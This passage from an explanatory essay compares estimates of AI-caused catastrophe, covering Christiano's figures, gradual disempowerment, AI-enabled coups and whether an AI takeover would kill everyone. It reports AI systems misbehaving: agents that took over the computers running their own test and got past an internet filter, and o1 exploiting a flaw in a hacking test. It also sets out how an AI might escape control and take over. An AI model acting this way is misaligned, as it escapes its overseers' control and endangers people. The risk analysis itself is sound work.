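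But the 2.6% estimate depends on a much stronger response than this, which Harms paraphrases as people catching the dangerous AIs, shutting them down, banning them worldwide and holding back development until they have solved alignment. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28. The Press Trust of India reported that another OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training on September 20, after which the company paused more of its work. Detection was also imperfect, since Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A pause of a few weeks shows that a company reacts to a warning, but it is weak evidence that rival companies and governments would agree to stop for years.

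The effect on the probability of disaster depends on how much the incidents change someone's estimate for each of these two stages. Suppose they lower the chance that ordinary training works from 70% to 50%, but raise the chance of a shutdown from 60% to 75%. The probability of disaster is then 2.7%, almost unchanged. If the chance of a shutdown instead stays at 60%, the probability of disaster is 4.3%. If the short pauses make a lasting shutdown look less likely, lowering its chance to 40%, the probability of disaster is 6.5%.

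## The view that humans will probably survive but may permanently lose a good future

Some researchers expect most people to survive the arrival of advanced AI but think humanity may still permanently lose a good future. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF at OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, published unusually detailed numbers for this view in 2023. He gave a 20% probability to most humans dying within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% to humanity irreversibly messing up its future in the same period.

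Public estimates of doom rarely give separate probabilities for extinction and for survival with a ruined future. Axios reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance in 2025 of things going "really, really badly". Hubinger's figure covers only extinction, and Amodei's may include disasters that people survive, so neither gives a separate probability for survival with a ruined future.

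### How Christiano reaches 46%

Christiano said he wrote his estimates down because people had misread some numbers he gave on a podcast. Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023) quoted two figures from his interview with the Bankless podcast, roughly 50-50 for "doom" shortly after human-level AI and 10 to 20% for an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. The second event is only one part of the first, so the two figures don't conflict.

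*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* gives his full list, along with diagrams that readers drew to make sense of it. His 22% for an AI takeover consists of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that those AIs build later. His 20% for most humans dying consists of 11% from takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. He adds another 15% for humanity spoiling its future in some other way during a period of very fast technological change. The total is

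22% + 9% + 15% = 46%

The sum leaves out the 11% because the 22% already includes it. Adding the full 20% for mass death would count that 11% twice and give 57%. The table shows how the events overlap.

| Outcome | Most humans die | Most humans survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| Mass death without a takeover | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| Humanity spoils its future in some other way | 0% | 15% | 15% |
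| None of these | 0% | 54% | 54% |
| Total | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The 46% probability of an irreversibly spoiled future includes 26 percentage points in which most people survive. On these figures, there is an 80% chance that most people survive, but the future is still irreversibly spoiled in about a third of those cases.

Christiano used "most humans die" to mean that more than half of humanity dies, which includes extinction but doesn't require it. If 60% of people died today, over three billion would remain. He gave no separate figure for extinction, but on these numbers its probability within the ten years can't be above 20%. If two thirds of the futures in which most humans die left no survivors, the probability of extinction would be about 13%, and the probability of permanently losing a good future without extinction would be about 33%.

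The 46% also depends on humanity never recovering from any of the mass deaths in the 9%. If survivors rebuilt successfully in a third of those cases, the total would fall to 43%. Christiano acknowledged treating mass death without a takeover as about as likely as extinction, which he thought was roughly right but wasn't sure of.

The claim that most spoiled futures have people in them depends heavily on the 15% for other mistakes. Someone who thinks the world is hard to derail without a takeover might give that only 3%. The total would then be 34%, including 20 percentage points for futures in which most people die. Christiano warned against relying on his precise numbers, which he said had "0.5 significant figures". He might say 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. Only his estimate for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

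### What he has said since

Christiano has given several new estimates of takeover risk, but they don't replace the 46%. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In *personal statement on joining the openai board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He added that most people could die if it happened.

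Christiano sounded more worried in November. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces a lecture in which he described a high risk of AI takeover within three years. He declined to give a firm number, but said the chance would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real chance was much lower, because he didn't expect them to go that fast. A week later he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the danger was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

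*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) made this estimate more precise than he had. In ratio terms, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is about 3%, so even his September figure of 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%. Still, he seems to have become more pessimistic. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him describing two large updates in two months, one from AI performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and the other from evidence from Anthropic and METR that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), his probability that progress would keep accelerating rose from 50% to about two thirds over the same two months.

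These figures are hard to compare with the 22% from 2023, which has no calendar deadline. Giving 15% to a takeover within three years and 22% to one at any time is consistent, but it leaves only 7 points for all later years combined, so we shouldn't assume that Christiano still holds the 22%. His view of careless development may have changed less. In 2023 he gave about a 50% chance of takeover by human-built systems if nobody tried to prevent it, which is close to the even odds he gave in 2026. The conditions aren't identical, but the biggest change seems to be how soon he thinks a takeover could happen.

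The 2026 estimates also leave out mass death without a takeover and other ways of spoiling the future, which together made up 24 percentage points of his earlier estimate. Adding those points to a new takeover estimate would mix judgements he made more than three years apart.

In the same lecture he said an AI accident was the most likely reason that most people in the room would die. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reported this as a warning that many people would most likely die in the near future. That is a stronger claim, since heart disease, for example, can be someone's most likely cause of death even if she will probably die of something else.

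### What would make the loss permanent

A future in which people survive counts toward the 46% only if nobody can later repair it. This could happen in several ways, each with a different obstacle to recovery.

If AIs took over but spared people, the AIs would prevent recovery. As Christiano describes it, anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. People might live comfortably, perhaps because the AIs cared a little about them, but Christiano would still call this the end of human sovereignty. People couldn't wait for their rulers to die, as they can with human dictators, because software can run indefinitely and keep copies of itself.

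People disagree about whether such a takeover could be stopped before it became permanent. Christiano thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, since the agents ended up controlling the computers that ran their own test. But they didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. He told Patel that humanity might struggle to recover from a similar incident with a much more capable model. Zvi agrees that the danger could escalate, because an AI that had seized control of its own grading might compromise the whole company to keep it. But he expects many people to doubt this, and he lists possible better endings, such as the AI collecting its reward and stopping there, or people noticing in time. Someone who thinks those endings are likely should count more of these incidents as temporary losses of control.

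In gradual disempowerment, people hand over decisions to AI one at a time, without any AI rebellion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this doesn't require any single transformative advance in AI either. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does those jobs better and more cheaply, organisations that insist on using people will lose out to those that don't. Institutions then have less reason to consider what people want.

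This loss could be permanent because people would have lost the bargaining power they need to reverse it. Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from automated companies and uses machines as police. A general strike would barely reduce its revenue, and protesters couldn't hope that the police would refuse to fire on them. The automated companies could also use their wealth to lobby for laws that made it harder to bring people back.

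*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two scenarios of this kind, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment could lead to unrest or a ban on automation, which might halt the process while people could still reverse it. Even if nothing halts it, people may not survive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford what they need to stay alive. Gradual disempowerment therefore can't be counted entirely among the outcomes in which most humans survive.

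A small group of people could also use AI to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. AI could remove that check in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later deploys. A small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a coup, hack its opponents and design weapons.

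Dictatorships have usually ended when the dictator died, his followers turned on him or another country defeated him. Loyal AI soldiers wouldn't mutiny, and AI surveillance could catch conspirators early. The dictator might use advanced medicine to stop ageing, or order his AIs to carry out his wishes after his death. Another country could still defeat him unless he could overpower every other state, so a permanent dictatorship would probably have to control the whole world. The democratic decline that forecasters estimate for particular countries is a much less extreme event.

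Humanity could also keep control and use it badly. Christiano's examples for the final 15 points include people "driving ourselves crazy" and "making unwise commitments". For example, governments that fear a war over space might sign a treaty dividing it up and build AI systems to enforce it forever. Later generations might discover that the treaty allows some of the owners to do terrible things, but be unable to amend it. An ordinary treaty fails when enough of its members stop supporting it, but the AI systems would keep enforcing this one even if every member wanted to leave.

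AI-written propaganda, or deliberate changes to their own minds, might give people values that they would once have found appalling. They would still have the power to undo the damage, but they wouldn't want to, because they would no longer see it as damage. An optimist can reply that people would have very capable AI advisers by then, who could warn them about such mistakes or suggest exit clauses for treaties that would otherwise be permanent. Such advisers would make these mistakes less likely if they were trustworthy and people listened to them.

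### Evidence from past cases

Historical comparisons offer some support for the view that AI is more likely to gain control than to kill everyone. Freitas-Groff estimated in 2023, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, how often similar events had led to extinction and how large a share of resources newcomers had gained. Depending on how he combined the comparisons, his average probability of AGI causing human extinction by 2070 was about 0.03% to 4%. His average for AGI control over the resources humans now hold was about 16% to 26%.

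But the second range is an expected share of resources, not a probability of takeover. An expected share of 20% could mean that AGI has a 20% chance of controlling everything and otherwise controls nothing, or that it will certainly control exactly a fifth. The chance that it controls at least half could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. It would be 40% if AGI controlled exactly half in 40% of futures and nothing in the rest.

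The gap between control and extinction also depends heavily on which past cases he uses. The table gives his weighted averages for several of them.

| Past cases | Measure of extinction | Measure of control |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 6.69% of other species die out | 5.99% of resources |
| Major or threatening inventions | 3.94% chance of human extinction | 13.67% chance of transforming society |
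| AI systems so far | 0.07% chance of killing everyone | 30.5% of the economy |
| Governments and corporations | None | 20% of resources |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% chance of human extinction | None |

The comparison with species, which people often use in arguments about superintelligence, doesn't show the gap, since its average for extinction is slightly higher than its average for control. The gap is much larger for AI systems so far, but that measure of control comes from forecasts of how much of the economy AI could automate. A company can automate a third of its work and still have human owners who decide what it does. Governments and corporations consist of people, so their share of resources isn't good evidence about what machines would take. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and encourages readers to adjust the results. The claim that control is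 much more likely than extinction is plausible, but these cases are weak evidence for it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a more direct reason for thinking extinction unlikely. It would require killing every person in every part of the world, and in *p(doom)* (2023) he wrote that he struggled to think of a realistic way for this to happen. Covid killed about one person in a thousand, and he doubted that even a nuclear war would kill everyone. He admitted that failing to imagine a way was not strong evidence, since people had once failed to imagine aeroplanes.

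Marcus therefore separated p(doom), the chance of extinction in roughly the next hundred years, from p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills at least 1% of the population, or about 80 million people today. He thought such a catastrophe much more likely than extinction, though he gave no number for either. In one of his scenarios, criminals who have bet against the stock market use AI to shut down the American power grid and internet. The United States wrongly blames Russia, and the two countries go to war. This scenario doesn't require superintelligence, and Marcus was more worried about people relying too much on mediocre AI. According to Antena 3, he has since told Business Insider that AI could make cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation worse, but that he sees no credible scenario for extinction in the near term.

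Marcus and Christiano both think disasters that some people survive are more likely than extinction, but Marcus is counting deaths and Christiano is counting permanent losses. Marcus's argument that extinction is unlikely doesn't show that a worldwide dictatorship is unlikely. People in remote places might survive a war that killed billions, but their survival wouldn't stop someone from ruling them forever.

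### Futures that are still undecided

Subtracting Christiano's 46% from 100% leaves 54%. That is his probability of a good future only if every future is either good or irreversibly spoiled ten years after powerful AI arrives.

Suppose a general uses AI to conquer the world during those ten years, medicine stops him ageing, and nobody can ever remove him. He controls humanity's future but hasn't decided what to do with the next million years. He may keep everyone poor and frightened, tire of ruling after two centuries and restore democracy, or think carefully for a thousand years and then build a wonderful civilisation. His world is not yet good, but humanity may not have permanently lost a good future.

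The partition therefore needs a third outcome:

P(good) + P(spoiled) + P(undecided) = 100%

If the probability of a spoiled future is 46%, the probability that a good future has been secured is at most 54%, and it could be zero, because the remaining futures may all be undecided. Many undecided futures need not involve a dictator. Ten years after powerful AI, people in a free and peaceful world would probably still be arguing about what to do next, and they could still make a terrible mistake twenty years after that.

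To estimate how often things go well in the end, we need the chance of a good ending from each undecided position. As an invented example, suppose the 54% consists of 10 points for dictators with unknown plans and 44 points for free societies. If the dictators have a 20% chance of ending up somewhere good and the free societies have an 80% chance, the total is

10% × 0.2 + 44% × 0.8 = 37.2%

This is well below 54%, even though the 46% hasn't changed.

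The objection can also lower the 46%. Christiano's last 15 points include permanent dystopias, but the rulers in some of those may still be able to change their minds. If 5 of the 15 points belonged to futures that were still undecided, the probability of an irreversibly spoiled future would fall to 41%.

One reply is that losing self-determination is enough to spoil the future. Christiano's remarks about human sovereignty suggest some sympathy for this, at least when AIs are the rulers. The general's conquest would then count towards the 46% whatever he did later. But a future in which everyone flourishes under a wise ruler they can't remove would also count as spoiled. Someone who cares mainly about how well people's lives go would not want to call that a disaster.

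Greaves's expected-value definition can be applied before we know what the general will do. If the conquest cut the expected value of the future from 60 to 20, with extinction at 0, humanity has lost two thirds of that value. This is an existential catastrophe at her 50% threshold, but not at 90%.

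## Whether an AI takeover would kill everyone

Christiano's figures imply that most people would survive in about half of AI takeovers. Yudkowsky and Soares think almost nobody would survive any takeover. Someone's view on this determines how far apart her probabilities of takeover and extinction can be. A 20% chance of takeover means a 20% chance of extinction by that route if every takeover would kill everyone, but only a 5% chance if one in four would.

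### Why an indifferent AI might kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares don't assume that the AI hates people. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and wants resources for something else. Plants and animals contain energy that it could burn to think faster or launch space probes sooner. The rest of the solar system contains far more energy, but the AI can take both. Surrounding the sun with solar collectors would freeze Earth even if the AI never touched it. The AI also has a reason to kill people deliberately. Humans who have built one superintelligence could build another that might seriously rival it, and killing everyone may be easier than watching them forever.

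People probably wouldn't be useful enough to a superintelligence for it to keep them alive. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that a human and an AI playing chess together now do worse than the AI alone. Another page there, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, compares people to horses after cars arrived, when a few horses still had work and others had owners who loved them. A superintelligence could get more use out of our matter and energy by rearranging them, so our survival would depend on whether it cared about us.

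In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky disputes some people's reply that Earth is too small to be worth taking. He calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he is rich. He might spend $77 on something, but mainly because he wanted it.

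An AI that wanted only a little sunlight would leave us alone, but Yudkowsky expects companies to regard such an AI as a failure and build a more ambitious one. Training on hard problems also rewards persistence. In one hacking test, OpenAI's o1 model found that the software it was supposed to break into hadn't started. It exploited a flaw in the test to start the software itself and make it output the answer.

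Training might still leave an AI with some concern for people, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this concern would take a form that saved anyone. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to edit it too, just as conservationists might remove child-killing mosquitoes from nature if they could. An AI that spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity to be destroyed. It might instead hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nematodes are people and build a paradise for them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and don't expect an AI to get even this close.

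*The problem* (2025), an introduction to the subject from MIRI, argues that most of the goals a superintelligence could have are incompatible with human life, so our ignorance of what it would want doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely. MIRI also reports that its research leadership would put the probability of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term. If all of that extinction comes through takeover, their probability of extinction given a takeover must also be above 90%, because the probability of takeover can't exceed 100%. The condition about policy is deliberate. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, Yudkowsky and Soares object to a single p(doom) because it doesn't distinguish between thinking the world can't prevent disaster and thinking it can but won't.

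Soares is less certain about literal extinction than the book's title suggests. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against humanity getting a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he would still say that the AI had killed people if it replaced them with an improved imitation.

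### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on takeover fatalities, estimated in 2025 that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about 50% of people on average across all the ways it could go. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with effectively all power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, but he thinks an AI with that much power would probably have a reason to keep them alive.

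Greenblatt defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He defines death broadly. If an AI rewires someone's brain without her consent so that she approves of everything it does, she counts as dead. Someone whose mind the AI copies into a computer counts as alive if she agrees to it or would be fine with it after thinking it over, and as dead otherwise. Humanity could therefore count as extinct while billions of rewired people still had living bodies, or as surviving when no biological humans were left. It also isn't extinction if well-informed people freely choose to die out. Greenblatt later explained that he imagined most deaths happening within a few years, with full extinction perhaps taking considerably longer.

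A takeover could kill people in three ways. The AI could kill them to win or keep power, and earlier failed takeover attempts could also kill many. Industrial expansion after the takeover could kill them, if the AI builds so much so quickly that the oceans boil. Or the AI could want people dead, or want to change them in ways that amount to killing them, perhaps because its training left it with an odd preference about humans.

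Industrial expansion contributes most to Greenblatt's estimate of extinction, although sparing people from it would take very little of the AI's resources. The AI could move everyone into shelters and then continue expanding, which would probably delay it by less than a month. Distant galaxies would keep moving out of reach during the delay, but Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually have. Keeping people only as software might take a trillionth. Christiano, replying to Soares, calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that on preserving nature, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

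The AI might still keep humans alive because it cares about them slightly, or because it expects something in return. Aliens that it expects to meet might reward it for sparing people. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which two parties who never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. In Christiano's example, people who have kept control of their own world run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and give resources to the ones that spare people. An AI that had really won couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it would have a reason to spare people, especially since doing so would take few of its resources.

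Greenblatt gives 85% to the AI having at least a small motive to keep people alive, and 20% to a small motive not being enough. The AI might be too impatient to wait a month. Several AIs might be racing each other, so that none could afford to slow down. Or the AI might never get around to such a minor priority. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is then

0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

or about 70%. He adds a little for the possibility of a much stronger motive, to which he gives 30%, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. This leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The table adds the other causes.

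| Cause | Probability of extinction, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead or drastically changed | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| Total, as Greenblatt rounds it | About 25% |

The 5% applies only if industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone, so the exact total is slightly below 24%, but the inputs are too rough for this to matter. In the 75% of takeovers that humanity survives, he expects 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of people killed is therefore

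25% + 75% × 35% = 51%

He has since become a bit less optimistic. In the discussion of the Redwood Research notes, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. If he meant extinction from industrial expansion alone, adding the other two causes brings the total chance of extinction to about 34%.

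### Whether slight caring is enough

A billionth of the universe may still be worth a lot to an AI. One participant in the Redwood Research discussion pointed out that it could be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends his whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than setting aside 1% for apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, but still prefer an extra galaxy to people.

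Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of its resources however much it had. He thinks humans often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His critics think this is a peculiarity of human minds that we shouldn't expect in a superintelligence. The two sides mostly agree that sparing people would take only a small share of the AI's resources. They disagree about whether training would produce an AI that judges the sacrifice by that share rather than by the absolute amount.

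A commenter on the Redwood Research notes accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument but put the chance that the AI has even a small motive to spare humans at only 10–15%. That included about 1% for preferences acquired in training, 1% for trade with humans in other branches of the universe where alignment had succeeded, and 5–10% for trade with aliens. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 10–15% gives an 8–12% chance that a small motive exists and is enough to spare them. Industrial expansion would then kill a large share of humanity in roughly nine out of ten takeovers, before allowing for AIs that don't expand.

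The commenter's main reason is that an AI would care about people for their own sake only if alignment went very well, in which case it probably wouldn't take over. A takeover is therefore evidence that the AI doesn't care about us. This is a good objection to expecting a takeover by an AI that cares a great deal about people. But Greenblatt's argument needs only a motive worth a billionth of the AI's resources, which would be far too weak to stop it from taking over. The objection also doesn't rule out trade, because an AI with no concern for people could still want what the aliens were offering.

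Trade turns out to do most of the work. Greenblatt later gave about 35% to the AI caring enough by itself. He gave about 75% to trade providing enough incentive, provided that the AI cares about such deals and nobody pays more for a different outcome. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.84

which is close to his original 85%. He agreed that they aren't fully independent, since if concern for other beings' wishes is rare, it will be rare among both AIs and potential buyers. If the AI cared enough only in cases where trade would have saved people anyway, the chance would be 75%. It also falls if many AIs ignore such deals. If only half of them would consider trading, and everything else is independent, the figure is about 59%.

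Buyers may also want something other than living people. A participant in the Redwood Research discussion suggested some might prefer humans in frozen storage, because they found us intellectually interesting or thought a captive population would change for the worse over millions of years. Storing people would also let the AI wait to see which buyer offered the most. This participant gave at most a 50% chance that trade would let people straightforwardly survive, and thought even 10% might be too high.

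### Deaths during the takeover

Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody. He finds it moderately reassuring that human coups often kill only a small share of the population. His critics reply that coup leaders want a population to rule and want other countries to keep trading with them, while an AI with enough robots has neither reason for restraint. Greenblatt answers that killing people also provokes resistance. An AI that is steadily gaining power may therefore do better by avoiding bloodshed, and once it is strong enough to kill everyone safely, it may have little left to gain from it.

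A weaker AI has more reason to kill people. If it is only slightly more capable than humanity, missiles, sabotage or a competing AI built by people could still defeat it, so releasing an engineered virus might greatly improve its chances. In his reply to Soares, Christiano considered conflict among powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Getting factories running a few days sooner could decide a war between two AIs, though it hardly matters to AIs as a group.

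This complicates the optimists' case for gradual progress. If capabilities rise slowly, people have more chances to prevent a takeover, but any takeover that still happens may kill more people because a weaker AI is carrying it out. Gradual progress could therefore make a takeover less likely but make extinction more likely if one happens.

### Levin's objection to the middle

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin expects superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He thinks humans would fight back rather than wait while the oceans boiled, and that either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids also tend to keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. Levin compares this pattern of very few or nearly all deaths to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half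 of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers.

He also questions whether a rogue AI would calculate what it would lose by sparing people. He says that when AI systems defy humans today, they have usually lapsed into a delusional or malicious persona, and that a superintelligence in that state might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so.

Levin gave a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny number of people surviving in zoo-like captivity, an 8% chance of superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance of it killing fewer than 1%. These figures are not conditional on takeover. They sum to 100% and include futures in which AI never takes over. Only his estimate that about 89% of people would die in expectation is conditional on takeover. He doesn't show how he got it, but the number follows if takeover means the first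 two outcomes and the middle one kills half of humanity on average:

(29% + 8% × 0.5) / 37% = 89%

On this reading, the 63% is his probability of no takeover, so in most of the futures with very few deaths, people kept the AI under control or aligned it well enough. A takeover would then have about a 78% chance of leading to extinction or to captivity for a tiny number of survivors. His probability of extinction alone must be lower, but he doesn't separate the two outcomes.

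Greenblatt's average can be consistent with Levin's argument, because an average death rate of 35% among the takeovers that humanity survives could mean that 35% of them kill nearly everyone and the rest kill nobody. But Greenblatt also gives 10 percentage points to industrial expansion killing a large share of humanity without killing everyone, and Levin gives good reasons to doubt that such an outcome would be stable. If all 10 points went to extinction, Greenblatt's probability of extinction given a takeover would rise from 25% to 35%. They could also go to survival, if an AI that cared enough to save some people would usually save the rest. The airliner comparison doesn't help us choose between these, because nobody in a crash has both the power to save every passenger and a reason to save only some.

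### A 91% chance of no extinction and a 65% chance of no takeover

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said in 2026 that he gave about 35% to an AI takeover within ten years. He also said that he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about how many people would die. He didn't give his own probability of extinction, but Greenblatt's 25% implies

0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875

or about 9%. There is then a 65% chance of no takeover in that period, a 26% chance of a takeover that humanity survives, and a 9% chance of one that leads to extinction. Someone with these views could truthfully report a 91% chance that humanity won't go extinct through an AI takeover in the next ten years, while giving AI more than one chance in three of seizing effectively all power. Using Greenblatt's 50% for deaths, about 17.5% of everyone alive would die in expectation, or 1.4 billion people.

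The takeover has to happen within the ten years, but extinction could come up to 300 years after it. The 91% is therefore not the probability that humans will still exist in 2036, which should be higher if AI takeover is the only danger. The 91% also leaves out later takeovers and every other cause of extinction.

Keeping the 35% fixed and changing only the probability that a takeover causes extinction shows how much depends on this dispute.

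| Extinction, given a takeover | Extinction after a takeover within ten years | Takeover within ten years that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (Greenblatt in 2025) | 8.75% | 26.25% |
| 34% (Greenblatt's later figures, on the higher reading) | 11.9% | 23.1% |
| 90% (the minimum that MIRI's figure implies) | 31.5% | 3.5% |

In the last row, the chance of avoiding extinction from an AI takeover is 68.5%, barely higher than the 65% chance of avoiding a takeover at all. The two numbers are almost interchangeable for someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, but not for someone who agrees with Greenblatt.

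### What could narrow the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as killing everyone. Participants in the Redwood Research discussion were split on whether an AI that scanned everyone's brain and gave the copies pleasant lives would have killed everyone or nobody. One of them suggested polling the public. A poll could show which definition of survival most people have in mind when they hear a probability of extinction.

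Experiments could also test how AI systems treat beings they weren't trained to serve. Researchers could give a model a goal, let it sacrifice some progress towards that goal to respect a bystander's wishes, and then increase the amount of progress at stake. It would support Greenblatt's idea of slight caring if the model always gave up about the same fraction, and support his critics if it stopped once the absolute loss became large. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably discount a reassuring result, since they think a superintelligence would have far more options than any model in a test, and might want something quite different once it had them.

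People will also learn whether one AI system is far ahead or several are competing, and how capable systems are when they first become able to attempt a takeover. This should improve estimates of how many people would die during the takeover. But Greenblatt relies heavily on trade, and no experiment is likely to reveal what distant aliens would offer in exchange for human survival. For now, people can change their estimates a lot just by thinking further. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* first gave 50% to a takeover killing more than 99% of people, then lowered this to about a third after a bit more thought and to 20% in a later edit.

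Greenblatt says people probably shouldn't act very differently if they come to think a takeover would kill 90% of people in expectation rather than 25%, or cause extinction 90% of the time rather than 10%. In any of these cases, a takeover would leave humans without power and probably make the long-term future much worse, so there are strong reasons to prevent it. Christiano likewise considers a 10% chance of billions of deaths unacceptable, and says that raising it to 50% or 90% makes little difference to how much he cares.

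The answer matters more to people whose main concern is whether they and their families will live. Another participant in the discussion with Soares argued that most people have this concern, and that telling them they will almost certainly die would mislead them if the real chance is much lower. The answer could also affect which protective measures are worth funding. Better defences against engineered viruses, for example, might save many lives if most deaths would happen during the takeover, even if the AI still won. They would do much less good if most people would die later, when the AI boiled the oceans.

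## The view that these probabilities are too uncertain to compare

Someone who can lower an estimate from 50% to 20% by thinking a little longer may not have had a good reason for either number. Some critics conclude that people shouldn't compare such estimates at all. They object that nobody has defined the event or can justify the number, and that the number doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Better definitions would specify the event, but they would do very little to justify the number and would make it only somewhat more useful.

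### What better definitions would fix

In September 2026 Axios defined p(doom) as the probability of an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario, which for some people includes losing control of society. The next month Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) defined it as the probability that AI kills us all. Christiano's 2023 figures would give about 46% under the first definition and at most 20% under the second.

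A p(doom) figure can mislead even when doom is defined as AI killing everyone. Someone who expects AI to kill 99.999% of people and keep the remaining 80,000 for study could truthfully report a p(doom) of about 0%. Deadlines also vary, with some people meaning the next ten years, some this century and others any time at all.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz takes the spread of predictions as a sign that "we are clueless". The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her alongside two forecasts. A group of nine forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. A larger study put the chance of one killing at least 10% of people by 2100 at 2.1%. But the same person could give both forecasts if she expected most of the danger to come after 2100, so the difference between them is weak evidence that forecasters disagree.

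Estimates also depend on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel that defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The panel judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause one by 2030. According to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, AI forecasting systems put the probability of AI killing roughly a billion people by the same year below 0.5%. These estimates could both be right, because a billion deaths is a much higher threshold than any the panel used for deaths or losses.

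Better definitions wouldn't remove all the disagreement, because forecasters differ even when they answer the same question. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

### Why the numbers are hard to justify

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite that tournament in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, but they object to governments acting on these numbers, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation. A forecaster could justify a number with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a record of accurate forecasts, and Narayanan and Kapoor think all three are missing for human extinction caused by AI.

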